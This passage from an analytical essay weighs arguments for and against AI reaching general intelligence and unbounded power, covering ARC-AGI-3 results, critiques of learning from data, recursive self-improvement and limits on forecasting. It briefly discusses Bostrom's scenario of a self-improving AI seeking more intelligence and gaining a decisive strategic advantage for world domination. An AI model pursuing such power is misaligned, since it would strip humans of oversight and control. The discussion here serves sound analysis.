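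In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by the amount of reasoning the testers allowed.

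| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score a lot when the model's memory was poor, but hardly at all when its memory was good. OpenAI had seen the effect of memory before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

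Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Astra reached 62.7 per cent with only its own notes to help it, six months after the best score had been 0.50. Human players can also remember their earlier reasoning during these games. The Standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing models from different companies, but premise 3 is about whether any trained system can cope with unfamiliar tasks, so the higher score is also relevant.

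Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation. This behaviour was nearly the opposite of the failures the organisers had described a few months earlier.

These results soon made several sceptical claims out of date. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had concluded from low early scores on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 that AI systems lack "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Chollet had said in 2024 that large language models were a dead end for general intelligence, and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats Chollet's claim and adds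 that no language model has come close to the mark on his test, which is no longer true. Chollet could fairly reply that Astra isn't the kind of model he was criticising, because it owes much to training by reward and to long written reasoning. However, Astra developed out of the line of research he had called a dead end.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so its low scores were never a representative sample of what machines couldn't do. Its tests select for failure, just as popular benchmarks select for success. When machines master one version, the organisers design another. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, reasonably argues that past victories over sceptics don't predict future ones. Still, if machines took only months to overcome the last few obstacles a sceptic named, the sceptic should be less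 confident about the next.

The 99.9 per cent result also isn't a measurement of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it measures efficiency by the number of actions taken within a game. Chollet's definition also takes account of earlier experience, and Astra has had vastly more of that than any person. Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models generalise worse than people was about this difference in experience, and the result doesn't refute it. OpenAI doesn't publish everything it trains on, so outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra had already practised. Games suit such practice because they are easy to restart and score.

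What Astra learns about a game is also temporary, whereas an apprentice who learns a trade still knows it the following year. Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so its new knowledge is in its notes and retained reasoning, and it loses a large part of its score when the harness keeps less of them.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but that users complained of failings. The gain in score would be a tenth of a point if the testers used the Provider Adapter harness, and very large if they used the Standard harness.

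Its results on office work are less impressive. One test consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model gave the correct answer on all five attempts for 62.5 per cent of the questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Anthropic model for most of his work.

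## Arguments that learning from data cannot reach general intelligence

The uneven record of the latest models leaves premise 3 unproved. Some critics go further and argue that it is false, because no amount of data could teach a machine everything that people can do. If they are right, the rising scores are weak evidence of how far the method can go.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the obstacle the critic sees. A critic may claim that no computer can do the task, that any computer would take too long, that a language model is the wrong kind of program for it, that learning it would take too much data, or that the task isn't computational. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments reduce to the claim that learning would take too much data, even when the critic seems to be saying something stronger.

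### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as letters and sounds. By "meaning" they mean the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Their argument has three premises:

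- Meaning relates expressions to something other than language.
- A model trained only on text observes the expressions and nothing else.
- Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.

If all three are true, such a model never learns meaning. This matters for general intelligence only if a system that hasn't learned meaning must also fail at things people can do. Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that it must.

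Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer nearly anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion, a compliment is enough of a reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot give her a useful answer.

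Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the unfinished sentence "Three plus five equals", and it continued incorrectly. They argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM" (quoted by Guerzhoy), meaning any language model trained only on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few examples.

Guerzhoy suggests that the prediction came from a mistaken picture of what language models learn. GPT-2's answers looked like numbers picked arbitrarily, as if it were an n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows the previous few words. An n-gram model can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because some of the digits it needs will be outside those few words. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and three co-authors made famous in 2021, relies on much the same comparison. It is a reasonable description of a language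 model early in training but becomes less accurate as training goes on.

### What the octopus could work out

In 2024 Guerzhoy answered the thought experiment with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The octopus could add any two numbers below 1,000 by memorising a million answers, or by learning the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The rule is much shorter, and it also works for sums that nobody has sent yet. Similarly, if A often writes that she has moved her catapult away from the water, the octopus may predict her messages best with a model of the tides. Real data are compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues argued, and the shortest description of what people write may well include a description of the world they write about.

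An experiment with the board game Othello supports this. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit. The model had worked out something like a board. But Othello is far simpler than an island with bears, and the researchers could generate millions of games.

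William Merrill and three colleagues studied in 2021 how far this can go in principle. They imagined a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value, but never what the value is. In a language like arithmetic, where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can go through all expressions in order of length and replace each with the first one that equals it. It would replace both "3 + 5" and "2 × 4" with "8", and so would know which expressions mean the same. But they proved that for some languages where an expression's value can depend on its context, as with variables in a computer program, no program can do this. It is an open question whether English is more like the easy languages or the hard ones.

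A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that even the successful learner knows only that "3 + 5" and "8" stand for the same thing, not what that thing is. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that this sets too high a standard, because a large part of a word's meaning is its role among other concepts. People use the word "inflation" competently without ever having seen inflation, and most of what they know about it comes from its connections with prices, wages and money. This argument is weaker for "coconut", because an octopus could know that coconuts grow on palms, float and contain a sweet liquid, and still fail to pick one out from a pile of objects.

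But a model trained only on text may need very little help to connect words with the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2022 that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could do this for a simple world after seeing a few examples. Once it had seen which positions on a small grid counted as "left", it could often identify "right". If a model has already learned from text how concepts relate to one another, a few examples may be enough to connect all of those concepts to the world.

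### Images, tools and actions

Bender and Koller restricted their claim to training on form alone. Guerzhoy notes that they left open whether a model could learn meaning from pictures paired with text, or from computer code paired with its expected output. Developers now use both kinds of data. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its loss falls when the network scores a picture higher with its own caption than with others. This is roughly like sending photographs down the octopus's cable. In 2023 Google DeepMind connected a model trained on web text and images to a robot arm. When someone asked the robot to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from several toys, although the model's training on robot movements had not included that request.

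A learner that only observes can confuse causes with signs, even if its data includes pictures. A barometer falls before a storm, and someone who had only watched barometers might wonder whether holding the needle in place would prevent the storm. They could find out by trying it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about such interventions and that learning from data alone doesn't provide this ability. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about what models can learn, since Pearl gives no reason to think that a large network couldn't represent causes and effects.

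Models that use tools do intervene, for example when a coding model runs its own program and corrects the errors. Text also reports many interventions by people, including every published experiment. Both kinds of experience are much richer for software than for plumbing or nursing, where trying things out is slow and mistakes hurt people.

Bender and Koller's argument therefore doesn't refute premise 3, which doesn't require training on text alone. It gives a good reason to expect text-only models to be weak at whatever people rarely write down. It may also be right that a system can do every task without meaning anything by its words, but such a system would still be generally intelligent in this report's sense, which concerns only what a system can do.

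### A proof that learning a mind takes too long

Cognitive scientists have also tried to refute the premise with a theorem. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They consider the idea that thinking is computation useful for explaining the mind, but dispute that it implies engineers will soon build one.

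They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can collect samples of situations together with what a person might do in each. She may use any learning method she likes, and the data contain no errors. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves as a person might in new situations, and it only has to do so noticeably more often than a program that acts at random. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, the program A must satisfy

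Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, random behaviour is right half the time, and a program that is right 51 per cent of the time might already be good enough. The limit on length stops the engineer from simply storing an answer for every situation.

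The proof shows that a fast method for this problem would also solve another one, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and is guaranteed that either some program of length at most K answers every question correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true.

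Suppose someone had a fast and reliable method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each question as a "situation" and its correct answer as the "human behaviour".
2. Run the method, which returns a program of length at most K.
3. Test this program on fresh samples.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, no perfect program exists, because otherwise the method would have found one that beats chance.

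The test in step 3 takes little computation. On 100,000 fresh questions, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time gets about 51,000 answers right, while guessing by coin toss will almost always get between 49,500 and 50,500 right.

But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including solving sudokus of any size and breaking ciphers. This hardness result is based on a theorem about learning programs that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists, even one that uses random numbers. If they are right, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

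### Why the proof doesn't apply to people

The reasoning from AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance is sound, but it requires the method to work on any samples that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. In step 1, the "human behaviour" can be the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy therefore objects that the proof does not establish what van Rooij and colleagues claim. It shows that some patterns are easy to generate and infeasible to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. The samples an engineer would collect from real people are highly structured, and the proof uses no facts about people.

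The same proof would apply to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 contest that made deep learning famous, with each photograph as the situation and its label as the behaviour. It would imply that learning to label photographs better than chance is intractable, yet networks have done it for more than a decade. They succeed because real photographs and their labels are nothing like the hard cases.

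Guerzhoy compares this to a hard problem that has easy instances. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. For 30 towns there are about 4 × 10^30 possible trips, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large map. But if all the towns lie on a circular road around a lake, the shortest trip is to drive around the lake. A proof that the general problem is hard doesn't show that a particular map is hard, which someone would have to show separately.

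AI-by-Learning only requires beating chance, and this very low standard makes the difficulty worse for van Rooij and colleagues. A language model that chooses from 50,000 tokens and correctly predicts a person's next token one time in ten is already 5,000 times better than chance. Language models do at least that well, so beating chance, which is hard according to the theorem, can't be what makes imitating people hard.

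People sometimes behave in ways that no feasible method could learn from samples, as when someone decrypts messages with a secret key. But another person couldn't learn to decrypt them from samples either, and nobody would say that person lacks general intelligence for that reason.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. First, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough for the theorem to be about human behaviour and not about patterns in general, and cognitive science is a long way from such a definition. Second, one would have to account for the inductive bias of the particular learning method. Trying to prove only that one part of human behaviour is hard to learn would not avoid the first barrier, because defining that part raises the same problem.

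He also argues from evolution. If it were intractable for any physical process to produce creatures that talk, the existence of people would mean either that P = NP, which would make the supposedly hard puzzles easy, or that something astronomically improbable happened on Earth. He would sooner give up the common belief that P and NP differ than accept the second explanation. It is simpler to conclude that producing such creatures was never intractable, which also fits his main objection better. The argument also weakens the theorem less than it might seem to, because evolution didn't work by imitating samples of anyone's behaviour.

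Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion for psychologists in 2026, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, and added that the sun will die before machine learning produces general intelligence. Intractability alone can't support a forecast like this, because it describes how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, not how much work a problem of a given size takes. A method that needs 1.001^n steps is intractable by the usual definition. For n = 10,000 it takes about 22,000 steps, which a phone can do instantly, but for n = 100,000 it takes more than 10^43. Even if human behaviour were hard in the required sense, the forecast would depend on where a human life falls on such a curve.

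They also call today's systems "decoys", meaning that they look like minds but careful tests can show they aren't. That may be true of particular systems, but without the theorem the claim depends on the tests, and newer models pass some of the tests that earlier models failed.

The theorem still adds to the list of patterns that no feasible method can learn, which is one more reason to reject the learnability claim in its most literal form. Van Rooij and Guest are also right that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. Sailors had tables that predicted the tides long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes them. A network that predicts what people do might similarly explain little about how they think. That is a serious problem for psychologists who want to use the network as a theory, but acceptable to engineers who only need it to do the task.

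### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, whose earlier papers doubted that machines could translate well or hold a conversation, make the most sweeping case. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that general intelligence in a machine is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept this core argument in the second edition, which still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. It runs roughly as follows:

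- To build a machine as intelligent as a person, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to emulate it.

They call a system complex if standard mathematics describes it only in part, as with the weather, an economy or a living cell. They contrast such systems with the solar system or a clock, which one can consider in isolation and predict almost exactly. In a complex system, new kinds of behaviour can appear, and outside influences keep changing what happens inside.

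They give several reasons why mathematics cannot adequately model such systems. One is that small errors grow. According to *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, an essay on the book, their argument starts from the premise that equations for many natural systems have no exact solution that anyone can find, and that the systems are also chaotic. They conclude that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

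Another reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases may not describe what happens in any single one. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50 per cent when a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40 per cent when it lands tails. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 per cent per toss. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, so over a long series of tosses nearly everyone loses almost all their money. Complex systems are also non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next can depend on the distant past as well as the last few steps. For example, a remark at dinner may make sense only to someone who knows about a quarrel ten years earlier.

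### Flying without feathers

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023) rejects the claim that engineers have to emulate a brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's 1977 remark: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport separates emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want only the results. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the same sums as a bookkeeper without containing anything like her neurons.

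This also greatly weakens the argument from growing errors. For example, one can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so two runs that start a millionth apart are unrelated after about twenty steps. No approximate model can predict the fiftieth number, but almost any run spends about half its time above 0.5, and an approximate model gets that right. Similarly, a weather simulation stops matching the actual weather after a couple of weeks but continues to produce weather that could have occurred.

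Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning would rule out a machine that predicts exactly what a particular person will say next month, but a generally intelligent machine needs only to behave as some capable person might. Rapaport points out that human abilities vary widely, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine's abilities would only have to fall within the human range.

Landgrebe and Smith often hold machines to a standard that people can't meet. They write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable in a complex world. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that the two should be compared by their total number of serious accidents. He adds that every model of the world, whether a person's or a machine's, leaves things out, and that this makes models useful, because an animal that took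 account of everything around it would never act.

He also finds that Landgrebe and Smith claim more than they support. They claim that a mathematical solution for complex systems is impossible in the same way as a program that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof for complex systems. They show that existing mathematics can't provide a solution, then cite famous physicists who doubted that better mathematics would be found. Even Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith use for their definition, reject the view that such systems are incomprehensible by nature.

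Rapaport's reply defends machine intelligence in general, but only part of it supports premise 3. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. But he suspects that learning from data may also fall short. In his view, systems like ChatGPT only seem to remember, reason and plan, and they will need help from programs with explicit rules and common sense. If he is right, machines can reach general intelligence, but premise 3 is false, at least for systems that learn everything from data.

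Later evidence is more favourable to learning. The first edition repeats Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could collect enough dialogue to train on, which now looks wrong. They also held that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, so the success of language models is especially awkward for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by a reader who wanted the best book-length argument against dangerous AI and was unconvinced, observes that the models had already mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning.

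The review also mentions a worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, that has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all their connections, but as of the review they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly take this as evidence that emulating a human brain is out of reach. However, engineers built machines that hold a conversation without being able to emulate a worm, which is hard to explain if emulation is the only way to build a mind.

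Landgrebe and Smith answer their critics in *Intelligence. And What Computers Still Can't Do*, arguing that language models only reproduce the most frequent and regular patterns in their training text and "know nothing about the world in which we live". This is the same dispute as the one about the octopus. The Othello experiment and GPT-6 Astra's success at games without instructions both count against the claim that such models can pick up only frequent patterns. Dependence on the distant past is also less of an obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith's book suggests. A language model takes account of all the text it is given, so it can use the ten-year-old quarrel if that text mentions it.

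### A distribution that keeps changing

The book's strongest argument is about sampling. Landgrebe and Smith argue that learning from examples requires a distribution to draw them from, and that a complex system doesn't have a stable one. New behaviour can appear at every stage, so the samples come from what they call a "constantly changing, evasive distribution". The guarantees of learning theory do depend on a stable distribution, so they don't cover a network that is trained on a country's economy before a war and then has to predict that economy during the war.

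People face the same changing world, and Rapaport asks why a machine shouldn't cope with it as imperfectly as they do. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't cope, but it isn't evidence that today's methods can. People keep learning all their lives, whereas a model like Astra keeps what it learns on the job only in its notes and saved reasoning. Astra's results suggest that this can work well in small, artificial worlds that respond immediately, but nobody has comparable evidence for a job that changes over years.

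The anonymous reviewer for Astral Codex Ten suggests that Landgrebe and Smith may have found an obstacle to proving that an intelligent machine is safe, rather than to building one. Engineers often build things they don't fully understand, so complexity need not stop them. But if the machine and the world around it are both complex systems, it may be impossible to prove in advance that the machine will behave safely.

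## From general intelligence to unbounded power

The arguments so far don't rule out that training could one day produce a generally intelligent system. Premise 4 also claims that such a system can improve itself and that nothing limits what it can achieve.

In his 2024 blog post "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, moved from a claim about learning to a prediction of almost limitless achievement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* quotes his central claim, that humanity has discovered an algorithm that can "truly learn any distribution of data", or even the rules that produce the data. Altman wrote that the algorithm gets better at helping people solve hard problems as it gets more computing power and data. He expects the results to include "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". He also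 wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though possibly later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*.

The claim about learning is a form of the learnability claim that is too strong if taken literally. No feasible method can learn the rule behind a good cipher, and observation alone may not reveal what causes what. Most real data are easier to learn than ciphers, but there is a larger gap between learning how something works and being able to change it. A perfect model of the climate could predict how much the world will warm under given emissions, but it wouldn't capture any carbon dioxide or get a treaty ratified. In Altman's account, people do the rest with the algorithm's help. He doesn't say that the algorithm's power has no limits, and that conclusion would need another argument.

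### Range, skill and effect

"Unbounded" can describe the range of tasks a system can learn, how well it can do any one of them, or how much it can change the world. A program that beats every human champion at Go has superhuman skill, but it can do only one task and has little effect on the world. An official with the authority to launch nuclear missiles can have a vast effect without being exceptionally good at anything.

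The learnability claim is about which tasks a system can learn. A system that could learn every task might still reach a ceiling in each, as a perfect player does in tic-tac-toe. Even if it did every task as well as possible, it could lack the materials, money or permission to do much with its skill. Premise 4 is about the system's effect on the world, so it needs an argument that these limits either don't exist or can be overcome with enough intelligence.

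### Machines that design machines

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still.

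AI research connects premise 4 to the first three premises. If a method can learn every task, it can learn AI research, and the resulting system can improve the method. For some of this research, a program can measure an excellent score, the time it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. There is no such score for deciding which ideas deserve months of work, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest at this.

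The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, separates it into propositions. An intelligent system will try to become more intelligent, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Its intelligence I then grows at the rate

dI/dt = O/R,

where O is the "optimisation power", or the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. As the system becomes more intelligent, it contributes more of the effort itself. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially. A system that pulled far enough ahead in this way would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough for "complete world domination".

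Benthall replies that recalcitrance may rise too, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If intelligence starts at 1 and doubles every month while recalcitrance stays constant, it reaches 1,024 after ten months. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort. Intelligence might then grow by only 1 every month and reach 11 in the same time.

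Benthall says this is "not a decisive argument", since nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves. It is also an argument about speed. Neither of the two curves has a ceiling, and the slow one will pass any level if it continues long enough. An explosion could end within a week if the system reached a limit. Whether improvement accelerates is therefore a separate question from whether it ever stops, and premise 4 depends on the latter.

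### Measuring the loop

Bostrom gave no units for intelligence or recalcitrance, so his equation can't be checked. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, have tried to quantify a similar one. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. If each improvement leads to a larger one, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

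They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From past data, they estimate that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. For the loop to return the full 1 per cent, a gain of 0.065 points must be equivalent to 1 per cent more research effort, so a gain of one point must be equivalent to about 15 per cent more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

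Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate is that each extra point a model scores makes engineers 9 per cent more productive. They assume no gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, because estimates of how much AI sped up engineers at the time varied and they don't find them conclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey engineers at Anthropic said Claude made them about four times as productive. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent multiply productivity by about four. At this rate, a gain of 1 per cent leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, which leads to another of about 0.3 per cent, and so on. The total is less than 2.5 per cent, which is a useful boost but not an explosion.

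Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and changing one assumption at a time shows how rough it is.

| Assumption | Gain per index point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Their main estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times | 9% | 7% |

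The second row may be the most realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the third row is also partly plausible, since coding agents have improved most in the past year. Cunningham and colleagues include the tenfold rate in the last row in their list of published estimates. Based on these figures, the loop is more likely than not still too weak to sustain itself, but the evidence is not strong enough for a firm forecast. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

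In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research, by the company's own measure, but the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take three quarters of the time, which is a speed-up of only a third.

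The pace of progress is also an unreliable sign of whether the self-improvement loop is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement than it took to make, and below 1 the effect dies away. Progress can be rapid below 1 if companies keep adding chips and staff, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

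### Why the loop might stall

I. J. Good thought that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, even fully automated research can slow down. If training a model consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, making that one a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half. Further improvements to it save almost nothing, so a spurt of progress ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

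Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large training runs far more than small ones. If that continues, a new algorithm would bring little benefit until someone built the data centre to run it. Companies can pay for data centres with revenue from AI, which adds another feedback loop, but construction takes time and meets opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

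The acceleration could also be narrow. Most valuable work can't be scored as quickly and reliably as a new method for training networks faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance quickly in programming, mathematics and other tasks that are easy to check, but slowly elsewhere. They add that a narrow system might happen to find a method that lets models learn from much less data, and progress could then spread quickly to other tasks.

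People close to the work disagree about how likely this is. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) whether AI progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. An AI could do that without speeding up progress, so these forecasts are closer than they seem.

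### The best possible forecast

Self-improvement might make a system as good at a task as anything could be, but on many tasks the best possible performance is still imperfect. The clearest limit is irreducible error, which remains even when a system uses all the available information as well as possible.

Forecasters often measure their error with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 given all available information. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast f has an expected score of 0.21 + (f − 0.7)², which is worse.

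| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

A superintelligence with the same information would also expect a score of 0.21, however hard it thought. It could do better only by getting more information. Suppose a private poll would show that the event's probability is either 0.9 or 0.5, and that both results are equally likely. The expected score would be 0.09 after the first result and 0.25 after the second, so seeing the poll would lower the expected score to their average, 0.17.

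Real scores are often lower than 0.21 because many questions have a nearly certain answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Nobody knows the lowest score achievable on these questions. If it is 0.08, superforecasters are already about as accurate as possible, but if it is 0.03, a machine could still cut their error by more than half.

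### Information that has to come from outside

Benthall argues that prediction is part of almost every useful ability, and that a system can improve its predictions in only four ways.

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions about what is likely, known as a prior. But it has no way of choosing these intelligently before it has seen any evidence.
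- It can get more or better data, which has no obvious upper limit but requires contact with the world.

A system that only rewrites its own code therefore runs out of improvements. To improve further, it needs hardware and data that it can't produce by reasoning alone.

Benthall's argument is weakest on priors. Researchers have greatly improved the priors built into neural networks by trying designs on many tasks and keeping those that worked, and an AI system could do the same. This would still be learning from data, as Benthall requires, but much of the data already exists. Accuracy and speed may also be far from their limits. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins much better than earlier programs did, largely by making better use of structures that laboratories had already published.

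Some tasks need no outside information. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, because the rules contain all the information needed to learn the game. Mathematics is similar, since the axioms determine what follows from them. Better algorithms and more computing power could make a system much more capable at such tasks. Benthall's argument applies instead to questions about the world, such as whether a drug is safe.

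Physics is one of these, so his argument applies to Altman's hope of discovering all of it. Two theories may predict the same results for every experiment anyone can afford and differ only at energies that no machine on Earth can reach. A superintelligence could choose the simpler theory and would often be right, but it couldn't know that it was. It might think of a cheap experiment that physicists have missed, or it might find that none exists.

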